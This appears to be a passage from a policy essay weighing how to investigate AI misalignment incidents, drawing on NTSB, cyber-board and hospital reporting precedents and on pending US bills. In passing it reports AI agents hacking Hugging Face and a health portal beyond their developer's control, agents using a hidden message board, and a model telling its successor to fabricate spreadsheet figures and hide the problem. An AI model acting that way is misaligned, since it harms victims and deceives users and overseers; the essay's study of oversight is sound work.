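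Congress has so far relied mostly on requests. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that Senator Josh Hawley complained about OpenAI's redactions and sent the company 16 detailed questions. Hawley also said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined his invitation to testify on September 30.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who examine only a model's behaviour, and not the test environment or management's decisions, may end up supplying the company's defence. METR's seven questions were mostly about behaviour, because OpenAI would not let it investigate the rest. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, likewise wants the government to examine systemic failures. A body with legal powers could ask what managers knew, which is probably the biggest gap in METR's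 report.

Congress would also have to decide whether METR could publish its own account after working for such a body. An agency's contractors usually need its permission to publish. METR might see far more than it saw at OpenAI but have less freedom to write about it, unless the statute let outside experts publish a separate statement.

### The transport board and who decides what it publishes

Arnold and Llerena take the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, as their model. According to the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*, Congress has charged it with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. The NTSB determines each accident's probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot fine anyone or order companies to make changes, but it can issue subpoenas, and aircraft operators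 must preserve wreckage and records.

The companies involved normally take part in NTSB investigations as "parties". Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote in a federal appeals court opinion that representatives of the manufacturer or operator are "uniquely positioned to shed light on what went wrong". Parties send technical staff, not lawyers or insurers, and agree not to release information from the investigation without permission.

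The NTSB enforces that rule. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash after the company published its own account of the data. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after Boeing briefed reporters about a door panel that had blown out of a 737 Max 9. The NTSB could still subpoena both companies.

| Stage | What the public receives | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
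| First days | Briefings on confirmed facts | The NTSB |
| About a month | A preliminary report, without a cause | The NTSB |
| During the investigation | Nothing from the parties without permission | The NTSB |
| At a hearing or near the end | A public docket of factual reports, interviews and data | The NTSB, within legal limits |
| Near the end | Each party's own view of the cause, usually in the docket | The party writes it and the NTSB releases it |
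| Usually one to two years | A final report with the probable cause and recommendations | The board's members, normally by vote |

Preliminary reports can be detailed. After an Air Canada jet hit a fire truck at LaGuardia Airport, the NTSB stated in its preliminary report that air traffic control had cleared the truck to cross the runway about 20 seconds before the collision, according to Clifford Law Offices' *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report on Crash at LaGuardia Airport*. Readers can learn what happened from such a report while the NTSB takes more time to work out why.

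The NTSB may publish a company's trade secrets without its consent if that is necessary to protect health and safety, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to object. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and METR had to accept this. Under the NTSB's rule, OpenAI would have argued for the removal and an official would have decided whether to allow it.

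The law is stricter about cockpit voice recordings. The NTSB may not release them, though it publishes relevant parts of the transcripts. Flying's *NTSB* reports that people used AI to recreate cockpit audio from images of the sound spectrum in the NTSB's dockets, and that the NTSB temporarily blocked public access to its files. An investigator of AI incidents could make the same mistake by publishing a chart that lets someone reconstruct information the investigator had agreed to withhold.

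Federal law also bars the use of the NTSB's final report, including its finding of probable cause, in lawsuits for damages. But courts often admit the investigators' factual reports, so a company that cooperates is only partly protected.

An exact copy of the party rules would have let a federal body keep OpenAI silent until the body was ready, delaying the July 21 post that prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. A law for AI incidents should let companies warn others and announce basic facts without asking permission first.

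### A board without subpoenas

The United States has already tried a safety board that could not compel anyone to give it evidence. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, under an order from President Biden, to review major hacks. Its members were officials and private security experts. The department later asked Congress to give the board subpoena power, but Congress did not grant it.

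The board's best-known report, from 2024, was about Chinese hackers who had broken into Microsoft's email service. Microsoft cooperated, and the board still concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The board also found that Microsoft had published an incorrect account of the cause and had known for months that it was wrong. Microsoft corrected the account only after the board repeatedly asked about it.

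This is good evidence that an investigator without subpoena power can reach harsh conclusions and publish them. But Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the government, and few companies can easily refuse a request from an important customer. METR does not have that kind of influence over OpenAI or Anthropic.

In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies. The board had completed three reviews. The government could dismiss the members without asking Congress because it had created the board by executive order, not because the board lacked subpoena power. An AI board would need to be established by statute as much as it would need compulsory powers.

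### The case for voluntary arrangements

Investigators can get access much faster when a company consents than when they have to compel it. METR entered OpenAI's offices eight days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the attack. California served its subpoena about two months after that first visit, when METR's report had been public for five weeks. A permanent agency could move faster than an attorney general who has to open a new inquiry, but a company can still fight a subpoena in court.

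Employees may also be more candid with investigators who lack legal powers. OpenAI's researchers told METR that OpenAI's models had been improvising message boards since May, although METR had not been investigating this. The researchers might not have volunteered it to an official who could pass it to a prosecutor, and their lawyers would probably have told them not to.

A company that discloses voluntarily can report things that no law covers. In September OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misaligned behaviour, with six cases. In one, a model that could not find the data for a financial spreadsheet left a note telling the model taking over the work to invent plausible figures and to mention the problem only if the user asked. No current American law would clearly have required a report, because nobody was hurt. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott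 az utódainak* (2026) points out that the six cases are a selection, and that the procedure does not require independent experts to examine every case.

Few people can investigate AI incidents, and most of them work for developers or a handful of nonprofits. A new agency would have to recruit from the same group at government salaries. It would also hold every leading developer's secrets, so a single theft could expose them all.

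Some developers have reason to distrust the government as well. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A company in that position could reasonably fear that officials would use an incident as an excuse to demand unrelated information.

The most serious objection to giving investigators legal powers is that developers would record less. A company that expects a prosecutor to read its transcripts has a reason to delete them early and to discourage staff from writing down their worries. Compulsory powers are of little use if the evidence no longer exists. Anthropic could find its January incident in August only because it had kept the transcripts.

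### What embedded evaluators have achieved

Developers are offering a voluntary alternative, with outside evaluators working inside the company before anything goes wrong. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators access comparable to employees', as Ranjit Singh (2026) notes in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*.

The promise has already produced some results. Anthropic has brought in METR and Accenture. In October METR also ran a pilot at OpenAI with deep access and found weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not verified the fixes.

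An investigator who arrived only after an incident probably could not have found those weaknesses in time to prevent one. Embedded evaluators also already know the staff and systems when something goes wrong. But Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version of METR's November report on the company's research, so employee-level access does not guarantee that the public learns much. The developer can also end the arrangement.

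Voluntary arrangements tend to put the companies that use them at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena observe that a developer that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays quiet. OpenAI has received a great deal of criticism because METR's report gave critics something to discuss. A rival that never invites METR in avoids this criticism, and goodwill between METR and OpenAI will not persuade that rival to invite METR in.

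### Evidence from other industries

Aviation supports both sides because it uses both methods. In 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction. A United crew had almost done the same six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, started a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976.

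Pilots have sent NASA well over a million reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. These reports are good evidence that people report near misses more readily to a body that cannot punish them. But the NTSB uses legal powers to investigate accidents, so the reports do not show that an airline would open its records after a crash if it had a choice.

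Hospitals show that a duty to report is not enough. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' own systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Hospitals had reported about 1% to state systems, partly because most of the events fell outside the states' requirements. The inspector general thought that staff had mostly failed to recognise the events. Developers could easily miss incidents involving AI agents in the same way. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI noticed the break-in at the Australian health portal for about 55 days.

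Evidence from cybersecurity supports the fear that companies will record less. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with people who handle data breaches. They found that lawyers often tell the firms investigating a breach not to write a report, because someone suing the breached organization might obtain it. Since the main worry in those cases is private lawsuits, the finding is a stronger argument for limiting how plaintiffs can use evidence given to a safety investigator than for denying the investigator the power to demand it.

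Subpoenas can also fail when a company resists or the record never existed. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, the drilling company Transocean fought subpoenas from the US Chemical Safety Board, and an appeals court settled the dispute only in 2014. In the Boeing investigation, Arnolt Center's *Fly By* reports that NTSB investigators reached Portland and were examining the aircraft in less than 22 hours. But Boeing said it could find no record of the work on the door panel, and it had recorded over the security video.

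The NTSB also lacks the staff to visit every accident site. Arnolt Center describes an analysis that found the agency had left the on-scene work to the FAA or others in roughly one in five fatal crashes over several years. An AI board would probably have to choose its cases too. Congress should set the selection criteria, because otherwise the board may favour the incidents that get the most press.

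On balance, this evidence favours combining compulsory powers for serious incidents with confidential voluntary reporting for near misses.

### Where the comparison with aviation fails

After a misalignment incident, most of the evidence is on the developer's own computers, and the agents under investigation may have been able to alter it. Plane wreckage, by contrast, usually lies somewhere the airline does not control, and flight recorders are built to survive a crash. Investigators of an AI incident would need to secure records within hours, so the developer's duty to preserve them has to begin before any official arrives.

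The NTSB can also rely on the parties to challenge each other. An airline may blame the manufacturer, the manufacturer may blame the pilots, and the pilots' union will check both. By contrast, OpenAI trained the models, designed their instructions, ran the test and kept the records. Hugging Face could have joined as a party and challenged OpenAI's account, but it had never seen the agents' reasoning. An AI board would therefore need more in-house expertise than the NTSB does, or independent experts to stand in for the missing parties.

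It is harder to tell that a model has escaped its developer's control than that a plane has crashed. If an investigation can begin only once loss of control is proven, it may never begin, because the proof comes only from the investigation. Arnold and Llerena made the same criticism of current reporting laws. LawAI wants California to base reporting on observable events, which would also be a better trigger for investigations.

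Aviation investigators can also take more time. An aircraft type stays in service for decades, so a report that takes 18 months is still useful, whereas an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period. METR probably needed more than four weeks, but an NTSB schedule would be much too slow for a first account of what the agents did.

The FAA can turn the NTSB's recommendations into rules. No American regulator has comparable authority over how a developer trains or tests its models, so for now an AI board would have to rely on embarrassment, lawsuits and the developer's own judgment to get its recommendations adopted.

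### What the bills would do

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed any of the bills below, and any it does not pass by the end of the current Congress in early January will lapse. The table lists the duty to cooperate with an outside investigator separately from the investigator's right to publish.

| Measure | Duty to cooperate | Investigator's right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, with a licensed verifier, for the largest developers | No, but the developer must publish a redacted report |
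| Anthropic's draft | With periodic evaluators, but not specifically after an incident | None reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Mainly a duty to be able to shut systems down | None reported |
| June House bill on dangerous capabilities | No, only a duty to report | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill | No, it would bar some systems | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with the Commission and its appointed experts | No |
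| United Kingdom | No general duty; AISI relies on agreements | None by law |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the **FRONTIER Act** on July 23. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is killed or injured. The Hugging Face attack would therefore very probably have qualified if the main model was large enough. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to send a confidential report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

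The strongest provision for investigators in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each of these developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation and give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. The verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first.

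The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could remove trade secrets and information about its security or risk-prevention methods, but would have to describe and justify what it removed. If the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would review it. METR had no such official to appeal to in August.

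The bill still falls well short of Arnold and Llerena's proposal. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, not reconstruct an incident. The developer would choose and hire the verifier, which would have no right of its own to publish. Developers and verifiers would have to keep reports and supporting material for five years, but this requirement does not clearly cover the transcripts of an incident that nobody has yet assessed.

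METR might also have trouble qualifying. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary would write the rules on conflicts of interest. METR's free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic could count against it. METR could work as a subcontractor, but the same rules would apply.

The bill would also replace the state reporting laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names those of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would leave generally applicable laws in place, so California could probably still issue a subpoena like the one it served on OpenAI. OpenAI supports the bill's independent assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

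Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, it would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, protect whistleblowers and submit to periodic evaluation. Evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

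Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. Hashim (2026) is harsher, arguing in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. That dispute is mostly about blocking models. For an incident investigator, the draft's main weakness is that models would be evaluated on a schedule, and none of the provisions reported so far would let anyone demand records after an attack. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

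**Other American proposals.** The AI Kill Switch Act would require some developers to keep a working means of switching off their systems, according to Benedetto and Lewis's *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (2026). The Indian Express adds that the act would create a framework for independent oversight, which may or may not cover incidents. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the June bill. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. What that bill would require after an incident is not yet clear.

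The European Commission can already demand information and appoint experts to evaluate a model, but those experts work for the Commission and cannot publish on their own authority. The UK's AISI needs an agreement to examine a developer's records, much as METR does.

### Designs between a contract and a subpoena

Congress could start by requiring developers to preserve evidence. The duty should begin when a developer first has reason to think that an agent has entered someone else's systems, and it should cover transcripts, server logs, staff messages and a secure copy of the model. It would expose few secrets because outsiders would get no access. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not copy the agents' message board until July 20, a week after the attack ended. If OpenAI's own alarm had triggered the duty, OpenAI would have copied the board only a day earlier, so developers also need to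 detect incidents sooner.

A preservation law would need a minimum period for keeping ordinary transcripts too. Without one, a developer could avoid the duty by deleting everything after a week. Storing hundreds of millions of transcripts costs money and creates privacy risks, so regulators could reasonably accept a shorter period for low-risk uses.

*Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, published in Common Dreams, suggests requiring developers to give investigators enough technical evidence to reconstruct what the system did, what permissions it had, which safeguards failed and what changed afterwards. This standard is easier to apply than a list of documents, because the important records will differ from one incident to the next.

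Governments could also make cooperation a condition of a licence. The FRONTIER Act would bar large developers from operating a frontier model without a current registration. Congress could require developers to agree, when they register, to admit an approved investigator after a serious incident. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court for something similar, an order stopping OpenAI's frontier work unless it has third-party oversight. A judge can impose such a condition on one company but is poorly placed to design one for the whole industry.

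Government contracts are a quicker route because they need no new statute. The Pentagon already requires many contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give it access for forensic analysis on request. A similar clause could cover incidents caused by a contractor's AI agents. But it would bind only companies that want the contract, and it would not have applied to Anthropic while the Pentagon was refusing to deal with the company.

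The lightest option is for developers to publish the minimum terms on which they will admit investigators. Singh links to one such document, AEF-One, on what evaluators should be able to investigate. For an incident, the terms should at least cover the period until the developer secured the evidence, allow private interviews with staff, and let investigators publish their conclusions and describe what is missing. A neutral person should settle disputes over redactions.

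Published terms would let everyone see when a developer offered less, though they would not bind a developer that had never accepted them. They would also spare METR from negotiating each point in the first days after an attack. Because METR could ask every company for the same thing, it would worry less that asking for too much might discourage the next developer.
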